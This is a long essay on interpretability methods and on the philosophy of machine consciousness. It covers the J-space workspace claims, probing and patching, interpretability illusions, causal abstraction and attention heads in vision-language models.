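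The word "before" needs some care, because the experiments compare separate runs with different tasks and do not follow a single count from one format into the other. The model might convert the count it uses for line breaks into a reportable one, or it might count the characters again differently. One could test this by altering the count that guides the line breaks and checking whether the reported number also changes. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

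Other evidence suggests that models work out more than they immediately need. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a sentence beginning "Michael Jordan". Studies of factual recall suggest that at the token "Jordan" a model looks up both "basketball" and "Chicago", before the text shows which fact it will need. If a question about the sport follows, the model can use information it has already retrieved. Nanda's comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of three responses that Anthropic invited.

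Wu's and Prinz's accounts of attention also give different results for the line count. If the model is a subject and selects the line's length to guide where it breaks the line, it meets Wu's condition even when the J-space contains no number. If the J-space stands in for working memory, then on Prinz's account the model attends to the length only when a task brings the count into the J-space. Claim (3′) fits Wu's account better because it does not involve report. The experiments do not test whether using a feature of a text in this way amounts to *perceiving* it.

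### Where the comparison with blindsight fails

Gurnee and colleagues write that their results have "the same structure" as blindsight. In both cases, information affects behaviour without being in the form used to produce reports. They make the comparison while discussing higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. On such theories, a blindsight patient represents a light but does not represent themselves as seeing it.

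The comparison with the line count fails at an important point, because the patient denies seeing the light when experimenters ask about it, while the model gives the correct line length when asked. Nobody asks the model for the length while it is continuing the passage.

Another difference is that the patient, GY, could answer direct questions about stimuli in his blind field, whereas the model needs the J-space to answer direct questions about a feature. If the two cases had the same structure, the model could choose the right count from two options while reporting that it could not tell how long the line was.

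The model's responses to the Spanish passage after the swap are more like those of patients with brain damage who cannot judge a disc's width but grasp it accurately. The model labels the passage French, but continues it in Spanish and still treats the French sentence as an intrusion. In both cases, an outside cause has damaged or altered the basis for one kind of response and left the basis for another intact. But the model confidently gives the wrong language rather than denying that it registered one, and there is no evidence that it has any experience that the swap could remove.

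Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether something in the J-space represents another representation, as higher-order theories require, or is just a more accessible representation of the same feature. The line count fits the second description, because "46" describes the line and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model also represents itself as registering the line's length.

### Whether the J-space is a global workspace

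The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. One might recognise faces while another controls posture. In his theory, a global workspace connects them, and what enters it becomes conscious. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long connections across the brain. It predicts that the workspace has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it, and that entry involves a sudden, all-or-nothing transition called *ignition*.

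The J-space has some of these properties. In the model's middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, as one would expect if many parts of the network read from them. A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

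Dehaene and Naccache, who have an interest in the theory because they helped create it, call the discovery a landmark. But in their first draft, they objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not demonstrated ignition, and suggested testing the model with ambiguous stimuli. The Anthropic team then blended the input vectors of two countries, such as France and China, in varying proportions, and put the blend into sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the activity for individual sentences usually settled on one country.

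That looks like ignition, but activity outside the J-space also became all-or-nothing, only slightly later and less sharply. A network that must treat each input as a particular word might well settle on one even without a workspace.

The results on capacity were also mixed. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but many of those vectors belong to related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also predicted that two mental tasks would interfere with each other. When the model copied a sentence while silently solving a sum, the answer reached the top of the lens on 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to keep a concept in mind, but two concepts did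 not interfere with each other.

Dehaene and Naccache's remaining reservations concern things that transformers lack. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, but a transformer runs through its layers only once for each token. They accept that successive layers might partly substitute for a loop, as might the model's rereading of the tokens it has written. They also point out that Claude has no body that feels pleasure or pain and no lasting memory of past conversations, so it probably has no sense of being a continuing self. These are good reasons for caution about comparing Claude's consciousness with a person's, but they are irrelevant to whether it can use a line's length without being ready to state it.

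Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that the word "workspace" can blur:

- A privileged *set*: some representations are available for report, reasoning and control.
- A privileged *stream*: these representations also form a unified whole, for example because they compete for entry or share the same mechanisms.
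- A *workspace* in the full sense: the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a set is strong and the evidence for a stream is suggestive. In a set without a stream, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between the two. The unusually wide effects of J-lens vectors don't rule this out, because the lens selects vectors with large effects. A full workspace would also need the separate modules that the theory describes, and nobody has shown that a language model contains them.

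They also suspect that the J-space only approximates the model's actual set of accessible representations. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each have their own J-lens vector, although the model may use a single concept for all three, and it may have concepts that no token expresses. So even if the line count is missing from the J-space, it might still be present in an accessible form that the lens cannot find.

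The claim about a set is enough to explain a feature that a model uses but is not yet ready to report. The claim about a full workspace matters to people who want to infer consciousness from it, and Butlin and colleagues are highly uncertain about that inference. They regard the results as evidence of access consciousness but note that phenomenal consciousness might require a living body, or particular kinds of senses or emotions.

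### A partial replication

Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights anyone can download. They calculated the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Swapping words in the J-space weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction. Telling the model to keep something in mind was moderately successful. They also found hidden English intermediate steps when the model answered in other languages.

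Other results did not replicate. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. A model might get from champagne to Paris through a general association with France, without identifying the country and then recalling its capital.

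Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. He takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace. The experiments he lists do not include the line counts or the Spanish passage, so his replication supports the general method, but the evidence for the two most relevant findings still comes from Anthropic's own work.

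### Whether the measure can test the theory

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what they infer about a subject's experience, usually from reports. The test is worthless if the predictions and inferences come from the same source, a problem Hoel calls *strict dependency*, because they can never conflict. For example, if a theory holds that consciousness is whatever a system can report, and researchers identify the system's conscious contents by what it can report, they are bound to confirm the theory.

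The Jacobian lens does start from reportability. Hoel adds that the simpler logit lens, which shows what the model would say if it stopped at a given layer, recovers much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A defender might answer that the proposed workspace can't be mere closeness to output, because it excludes the final layers, where the activity is closest to the model's words. Hoel replies that the researchers chose to exclude those layers. They call their own judgment about where the workspace ends "somewhat post-hoc".

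This seems to be a sound objection to inferring *consciousness* from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues do not draw that inference, but the objection applies to anyone who equates consciousness with global access and then cites the J-space as confirmation. It also weakens the comparison between 59% and 5%.

This objection does not explain away the other findings. Reportability and internal reasoning could have relied on different representations, though Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. The model might have used one representation of a spider to work out the number of legs and another to say "spider". Nor does the lens's definition explain the result for the Spanish passage. Continuing a text and naming its language both involve producing words, so if the J-space simply measured influence on output, replacing "Spanish" with "French" should have disrupted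 both. Instead, the replacement changed the language the model named but did not affect how it continued the passage. This test could have contradicted Gurnee and colleagues, and its result concerns what the model does with a feature, not what it experiences.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors fall into three distinct blocks of layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call sensory, workspace and motor. Hoel ends by citing an early analysis of open models in which the blocks are missing or too numerous, though many of these models can also reason in several steps. Nanda likewise found less distinct blocks in Qwen, and the middle one consisted of two or three overlapping bands. If that pattern holds, multi-step reasoning doesn't require three distinct blocks, and the case for a single workspace common to language models is weaker. A model could still keep a line's length in one format for breaking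 lines and another for answering questions, however many blocks its layers form.

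## How to show that a feature was present and used

Researchers usually study a model's internal activity after it has answered. A record of that activity is more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because it consists of the numbers the model computed on the way to its answer. People sometimes invent reasons when they explain a choice later, and a language model's account of how it added two numbers can be just as unreliable. If nobody kept the record, researchers can run the same model on the same tokens and get the same numbers again, apart from small rounding differences. The only random step is picking a token from the final probabilities.

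Only the interpretation is added afterwards, when someone decides that a pattern in those numbers stands for the number of legs, and that decision may be wrong. An intervention also creates a new run, in which the model is in a state that its input did not produce, so the new run may be a poor guide to the original one.

A study of a system's internals can support three claims about a feature F, each stronger than the one before:

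- **Readable:** an observer could tell from the system's activity whether F was in the input.
- **Used:** the system's output depended on that activity because of the information it carried about F.
- **Attended to:** the system also selected F over other things.

Claim (1) of the argument needs all three.

### What a probe can read

A linear probe takes a vector of activity, h, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

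where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples whose labels they know, then test the probe on new ones. If it can tell French passages from Spanish ones, the activity contains information about the language.

A probe's success at detecting French may reflect the passages more than the model. French passages are full of words like "dans" and "avec", so a probe that saw only the words could do equally well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore propose training the same kind of probe on the input itself. They count what a probe finds inside a network as learned only if the probe of the input fails. This test can exclude even some facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of which country, because simple counts of which words occur near each other already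 contain a rough linear model of them.

The probe may also have learned to do the task itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. They gave words arbitrary labels, which a probe can only memorise, and compared its accuracy on those labels with that on the real ones. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, its success would mostly reflect its own ability to learn.

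A simple probe memorises less, but it may miss a feature that the model stores in a complicated form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list several proposals for balancing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and say that researchers never settled the debate. Researchers now usually hold that even a linear probe needs suitable controls, and that they have to test separately whether the model uses the feature.

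In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a feature. They removed the information that let a linear probe read the feature, then checked whether the model's predictions changed. How easily a probe could read a feature was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a recent case in which a probe could read the moral framing of a question from a model's activity, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

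Removing F can change the output for unrelated reasons if it also damages other information. The output can also stay the same even though the model normally uses F, because another part of the model may have taken over. Researchers have found components in language models that are normally inactive and start to contribute only when an earlier component fails.

### Decoding what people do not see

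Neuroscientists face the same problem. A brain scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue, and a classifier can often identify what a person is looking at from the pattern. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticised the assumption that a pattern of brain activity represents whatever researchers can decode from it. Decoding shows that the information is available to an experimenter with a scanner and labelled examples, but the rest of the brain may be unable to extract it or may not use it.

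A defender can reply that a linear classifier adds up weighted signals, roughly as a neuron does with its inputs, so other neurons could extract whatever information the classifier does. That makes linear decoding better evidence than decoding with a more powerful method, but it doesn't show that other neurons actually use the information.

Mei, Santana and Soto (2022), in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, decoded items that people were not conscious of seeing. The information was spread along the brain's pathway for recognising objects and into parietal and frontal areas, which many theories associate with consciousness. Classifiers trained on consciously seen items also worked on the unseen ones. Because these classifiers were not trained on unseen items, they could not have been fitted to anything peculiar to them, which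 suggests that the brain represents seen and unseen items in partly the same way.

Mei and colleagues also simulated processing without perceptual sensitivity in artificial networks doing a similar visual task. The result resembles the model that answered "four" although a probe could find the fifth leg. In both the people and the networks, the decoding shows that the information was present. To show that the brain used it, researchers would have to change the activity that carries it, which they can rarely do precisely in people, whereas they can change any value in an artificial network.

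### Swapping one feature between two inputs

*Interchange intervention* is another name for patching. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in F, copy the activity they think carries F from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as it should.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists use with children and chimpanzees. One version shows two shapes and two faces, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that can do such a task. Suppose that a diamond and a smile are each coded as 1, and a square and a frown as 0. If x₁ and x₂ are the shapes and x₃ and x₄ are the faces, the network's first layer computes

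u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Both shape units are 0 when the two shapes match, and one of them is 1 when the shapes differ. The face units work the same way, and later layers derive the answer from these four numbers.

| Run | Shape units | Face units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two diamonds, two smiles | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| B: two diamonds, a smile and a frown | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | No |
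| A with B's face units | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | No |
| A with B's shape units | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| C: a diamond and a square, two smiles | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| C with B's face units | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |

Inputs A and B differ only in whether the faces match. Copying the face units from B into A changes the answer, but copying the shape units does not. The last row is even better evidence, because it also counts against the idea that the face units simply push the network towards "no". Neither B nor C gets a "yes" by itself, but the combination does, because the network now treats both pairs as different.

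Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. A high score is evidence that the network follows the proposed steps, at least for the inputs tested.

Trained networks rarely divide the work so neatly. When Geiger and several colleagues trained a network on this task, they found no set of units that carried one comparison and nothing else. The comparisons appeared only after they rotated the space of activity, so that each new axis combined many units. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which combination to swap. If v is a direction of length 1, the swap is

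h(new) = h(base) + [v·(h(source) − h(base))]v.

The swap replaces the activity along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. DAS adjusts v until the swap produces the output the researchers want, which is also the method's main weakness.

### From use to representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for part of a system to represent a property while the system does a task. The part must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information for the task, and the part must be able to *misrepresent* the property.

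The face units meet all three conditions. They carry information about whether the faces match, and the network's answer depends on that information. They can also be wrong. If a researcher sets them to 1 and 0 while both faces are smiling, the network treats the faces as different and may answer wrongly. Burge's definition of perception also requires the possibility of error.

Error is harder to identify in a trained network that nobody designed. Suppose a network does the task perfectly, except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly follows a slightly odder rule with an exception for it. Geiger and colleagues say the simpler rule may explain more, for instance if further training tends to correct the mistake. Whether a state counts as a misrepresentation then depends partly on which explanation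 of the whole network is best.

A successful swap also does not determine exactly what a state represents. Williams and colleagues point out that a theory of representation has to explain why a state stands for cats and not for cat-shaped things. Swapping activity between a picture of a cat and a picture of a car cannot distinguish these two possibilities. Researchers would need a third picture that shows something cat-shaped that isn't a cat, such as a cushion.

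Geiger and colleagues give a general account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm, based on *causal abstraction*. It requires a translation, τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and another, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

In the example, changing the face units and then translating the result gives the same state as changing "the faces match" to "the faces differ" in the algorithm. The definition therefore covers what would happen under many changes, whereas a probe measures only correlations. But the definition doesn't specify which translations to allow.

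### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the output in the expected way through a route the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

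Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in activity from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in a run on 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. The swap used a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally silent.

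Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model rates "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John", partly by using information about which name came first. They used DAS to find one direction carrying this information in an MLP and another in the residual stream, then measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the gap between the right name and the wrong one. A 100% reduction removes the gap, and a larger one reverses it.

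| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity there | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the residual stream direction is genuine. They had tested both on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so success on new examples does not rule out a dormant pathway. They even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

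Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". (This is the computer scientist Zhengxuan Wu, not the philosopher Wayne Wu.) They tested the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is genuine, by removing the disconnected part of its direction, which cannot affect the output. The swap then produced 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction would look like an illusion too.

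However, that number depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not restore its length before the swap, though they say that Makelov and colleagues did so in their own experiments. Wu and colleagues expected that restoring the length would make the discrepancy larger, but the output is then exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. The direction that combines the first two units also gives 5 under the same test. We therefore cannot tell from the small network whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones, and the evidence for the test has to come from GPT-2.

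Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half is important even if it seldom changes the answer. Their argument is reasonable for components that normally contribute to the task, but the two groups disagree about whether this one does.

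Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the model's hidden structure. That is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, because the swap does change the output. But whether the model *used* a feature depends on the original run, in which the dormant pathway did nothing. The two groups are closer than their titles suggest. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the published version of the paper it answered (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract warns only against "naïve approaches" to such swaps.

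### When a part does more than the whole

The residual-stream direction had a larger effect than all the activity there (140.7% against 123.6%), which is odd if the direction is only one part of that activity. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping separate parts add up to the effect of swapping everything. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a net effect in the opposite direction.

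In one demonstration, a small Qwen model has to continue a film review with "terrible" or "great". Effects are scaled so that replacing the entire input has an effect of 1. Swapping all the activity at the last point before the output also has an effect of exactly 1, because everything the model does passes through that point. Swapping only a direction learned by DAS had an effect of 2.98, so swapping the rest of the activity would have pushed the answer back by about 2.

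The directions DAS finds can have a larger effect than replacing the input, largely because its training usually rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded directions for matching the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

They recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of all the activity in the same place, which involves no learning. The table shows some results for the film review.

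| Place in the model | Learned direction | All the activity |
|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 |
| Just before the output | 2.98 | 1 |

At "sweet", the learned direction has about as much effect as the model's own activity. At "cherished", the method adds most of the effect. At "I", the learned direction changes the answer slightly, but the model's own activity has no measurable effect, so the swap is not evidence that the model uses that position.

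The comparison uses only the size of an effect, so it can give the wrong result. In the network that copies its input, the misleading direction would pass because it has the same effect as swapping all three units. In GPT-2, the comparison would correctly flag the MLP direction, but it would also flag part of the effect of the residual-stream direction, which other tests support.

Swapping everything can also hide a feature that the model uses. If one part of a layer pushes the answer up because of F and another part pushes it down by the same amount, the total effect is zero. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe their dormant pathways this way, but they find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain pairs that cancel so exactly. Such cancellation remains possible in a single layer, and researchers could check for it by swapping the two parts separately.

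Tanyel and Ayvaz tested swaps that were learned through training. Swaps in the J-space use vectors derived from average effects on the model's output, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's figures don't carry over to them.

### Translations that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a direction, so it assumes the network stores features in a linear form. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this assumption, *any* algorithm for a task can be matched to *any* network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce every possible output. The network also has to be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

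If a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible translation can compute the right answer itself and then map it to a state that makes the network output that answer. The apparent match between network and algorithm then comes from the translation.

This happened in their experiments, which tested a group of small language models called Pythia on sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible translation, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. One Pythia model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible translation fitted it almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of a linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

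That pattern makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the intuition formally. A linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the translation too had learned some of the task. The old question of how powerful a probe may be now applies to translations as well.

Sutter and colleagues also found that the flexible translations had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. A translation that had captured how a model keeps track of names should work for new names.

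Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of failure. They accept that, on a minimal definition, a network carries out every algorithm that some translation fits. But they deny that every such algorithm *explains* what the network does, because a good explanation should predict the network's behaviour in new situations. A child who compares shapes and faces by the proposed method should also manage with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, they were not using the method that the first test seemed to show.

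They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations strikingly difficult to learn. This is true of one algorithm, for which accuracy stayed around 50%, but flexible translations did very well on the others. So difficulty of learning offers little protection, and we have to rely mainly on the test on new cases. As evidence that we can, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating the relevant variables with linear translations helped predict how models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

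A test on new cases can expose a translation that fits only the examples it was built from, but it can't rule out a dormant pathway, which can be just as general as an active one. GPT-2's misleading direction, for example, also worked for new names. Researchers therefore also need the comparison with the model's ordinary activity.

### Several explanations of one network

A network may also fit more than one explanation even when researchers search exhaustively and allow only simple translations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried every way of deleting parts of the network.

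They found 85 different sub-networks that could each do the whole task alone. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical operations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 places, or combinations of places, where one or the other fitted perfectly. Larger networks had more explanations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number no longer clearly fell after four tasks.

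One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Only the first method uses the feature "both are 1". If both methods fitted a network equally well, the usual tests could not show whether it used that feature.

Some philosophers would accept having several explanations. Williams and colleagues note that biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. But Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose, and these conflict over what the network computes on the way to its answer.

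There are so many explanations partly because the criteria are lenient. A sub-network that can do the task on its own may not be the one that does it in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. That would exclude many candidates, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one. They also considered choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise equal rival. Their networks were tiny, and they could not search a language model in the same way. But they did find 3,209 working sub-networks in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs in at least one more realistic task.

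Researchers can show that a model used F without fully explaining the model, as long as F has a role in every explanation that survives the tests. For example, they might not know how a model chooses the language of its reply. They could still swap all the activity at one layer between a French and a Spanish passage about the same subject, without training anything. If the language of the reply followed the swap, and kept doing so for new subjects and styles, this would show that the model used the language of the passage, even if the remaining explanations disagreed about nearly everything else.

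## How to show that a feature was attended to

A system that attends to a feature selects it over competitors for the task. A program that adds two numbers uses both without attending to either, because it selects nothing. A system that attends *by* a feature uses it to select something else, as a person waiting for a ride-share car of a known colour uses the colour to pick out the car.

### Three tests of selection

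Four programs each take two numbers, x and y. The influence of x is how much the output changes when x goes up by 1.

| Output of the program | Influence of x | Does it select? |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Always 1 | No |
| x × y | Equal to y | No |
| The larger number | 1 if x is larger, 0 if y is larger by at least 1 | Yes, by size |
| The number the user names | 1 if the user names x, otherwise 0 | Yes, by request |

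A *competitor test* keeps feature F the same and strengthens a rival. If the system selects between them, F should lose influence on the output and the rival should gain it. A program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, passes this test. Addition fails because x has the same influence whatever y is, and multiplication fails because a larger y gives x *more* influence. Researchers also have to check that F is still readable from the system's activity, because a rival can reduce F's influence by obscuring it, as traffic noise obscures a voice, without any selection between them.

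In a *task test*, the input stays the same and the task changes. F should have more influence when the task requires it. The program that returns the number the user names passes this test but fails the competitor test, and the program that returns the larger number does the reverse. People's attention to a sudden flash can also fail the task test, because the flash draws their attention whatever they are doing. So failing one test does not prove that a system selects nothing.

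Neither test identifies which part of the system does the selecting. A *selection test* changes the internal state thought to determine which candidate wins, but leaves the input and the candidates' representations unchanged. If that state does the selecting, the output should switch to the new winner. Like any intervention, this one could work through a pathway that is normally inactive, so evidence from an ordinary run is still needed.

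### What an attention map can show

An attention map shows where a model's attention weights fall. In 2019, two pairs of researchers argued about whether such a map explains the model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied networks that read a text word by word and then used attention to combine the results, for instance to judge whether a film review was positive. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, and still get almost the same answer.

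This can happen when positions have similar values. If two positions both have the value 5, their weighted sum is 5 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. In these networks, each word's vector already contained information about its neighbours, so moving weight from one word to another could make little difference.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an answer can have more than one explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not discredit the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one example at a time, without checking whether a trained model could produce such weights. On some of the datasets, equal weights on every word worked about as well as learned ones, so results on those datasets were weak evidence about attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler network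 that could not combine neighbouring words. It performed better with the original weights than with the deliberately misleading ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

Interpretability researchers now generally treat an attention map as a hypothesis to test by intervention, partly because a large attention weight can transmit very little information. A single map is also not enough for the competitor test or the task test, because it covers only one input and one task.

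### Heads that follow the question

A series of maps for different questions about the same picture is more informative. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, joined six comic panels into a strip and asked the model Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn. For each of the model's 1,152 attention heads, they recorded A(k, j), the attention on panel j when the question was about panel k. A head's *gaze score* is its average attention to the panel in question:

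gaze score = [A(1,1) + A(2,2) + … + A(6,6)] / 6.

A head that always puts 0.5 of its attention on the panel the question asks about scores 0.5, while a head that puts 0.6 on the first panel regardless of the question, and none on the others, scores only 0.1.

The 100 heads with the highest scores are the *gaze heads*. When the model described a strip freely, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel in step with the text. Gandikota and Bau measured this using the method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which accounts for the size of the value vectors.

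The researchers then ran a selection test in which they restricted the gaze heads to one panel of the picture and asked the model for the main event in the strip, without naming a panel. Another model judged which panel the answer described. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| The 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Randomly chosen other heads | 14.6% |
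| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% (the output was mostly nonsense) |

The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When the researchers directed the gaze heads to an object, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads.

What the gaze heads read therefore largely determines what the model describes. But the experiment leaves open whether these heads make that choice in an ordinary run. Similarly, if someone turns your head towards a window, you will describe the view, but this doesn't show that your neck normally chooses where you look. The experiment also concerns regions of a picture, so it does not show which feature of a region the model selected.

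Redirecting heads chosen in the same way succeeded 62.7% to 72.9% of the time in six other models from the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL families. The success rate was only 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5, 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT and 8.3% in Bunny, and Gandikota and Bau conclude that these three models have no comparable set of heads. They suggest that gaze heads form when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model. Ovis and Bunny use the same encoder, but only Ovis's developers trained it further. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

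LLaVA models can still answer questions about pictures, so they may select in some other way, perhaps through many heads that each contribute a little. The lack of gaze heads is not evidence that a model does not attend, but it makes a map of a few heads in a LLaVA model weaker evidence of selection than a similar map in Qwen3-VL.

### Choosing a panel and reading it

A later study by the same group, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), separates choosing a panel from reading its letter. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips in which each panel contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" To answer, the model has to select a panel by its shape and then read the letter.

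They compared pairs of runs with different pictures and different questions. A simplified example with four panels shows the design:

| Panel | Run 1 (asks for the star) | Run 2 (asks for the heart) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Star, A | Circle, J |
| 2 | Heart, B | Square, K |
| 3 | Circle, C | Heart, L |
| 4 | Square, E | Star, M |

The model normally answers "A" in run 1. The researchers then copy activity from run 2 into run 1, and the new answer shows what information that activity carried. The percentages come from the real experiment.

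| What the copied activity carries | Answer in run 1 | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The request: look for a heart | B | 81.0% |
| The layout: the star is in panel 4 | E | 83.1% |
| Both: the heart is in panel 3 | C | 95.0% |

At the word for the shape, the queries of a few heads encoded the request, and the keys those heads read from the picture encoded the layout. Changing the queries is a task test inside the model, and changing the keys is a competitor test. The last row is the most convincing because panel 3 of run 1 contains neither a star nor a heart, so the model had no reason to answer "C" unless the intervention had transferred the choice of a panel. If the copied activity had contained a finished answer, the model would have said "L".

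Most of this matching happens in other heads, before the gaze heads use the result. When the researchers transferred a new choice of panel but kept the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases.

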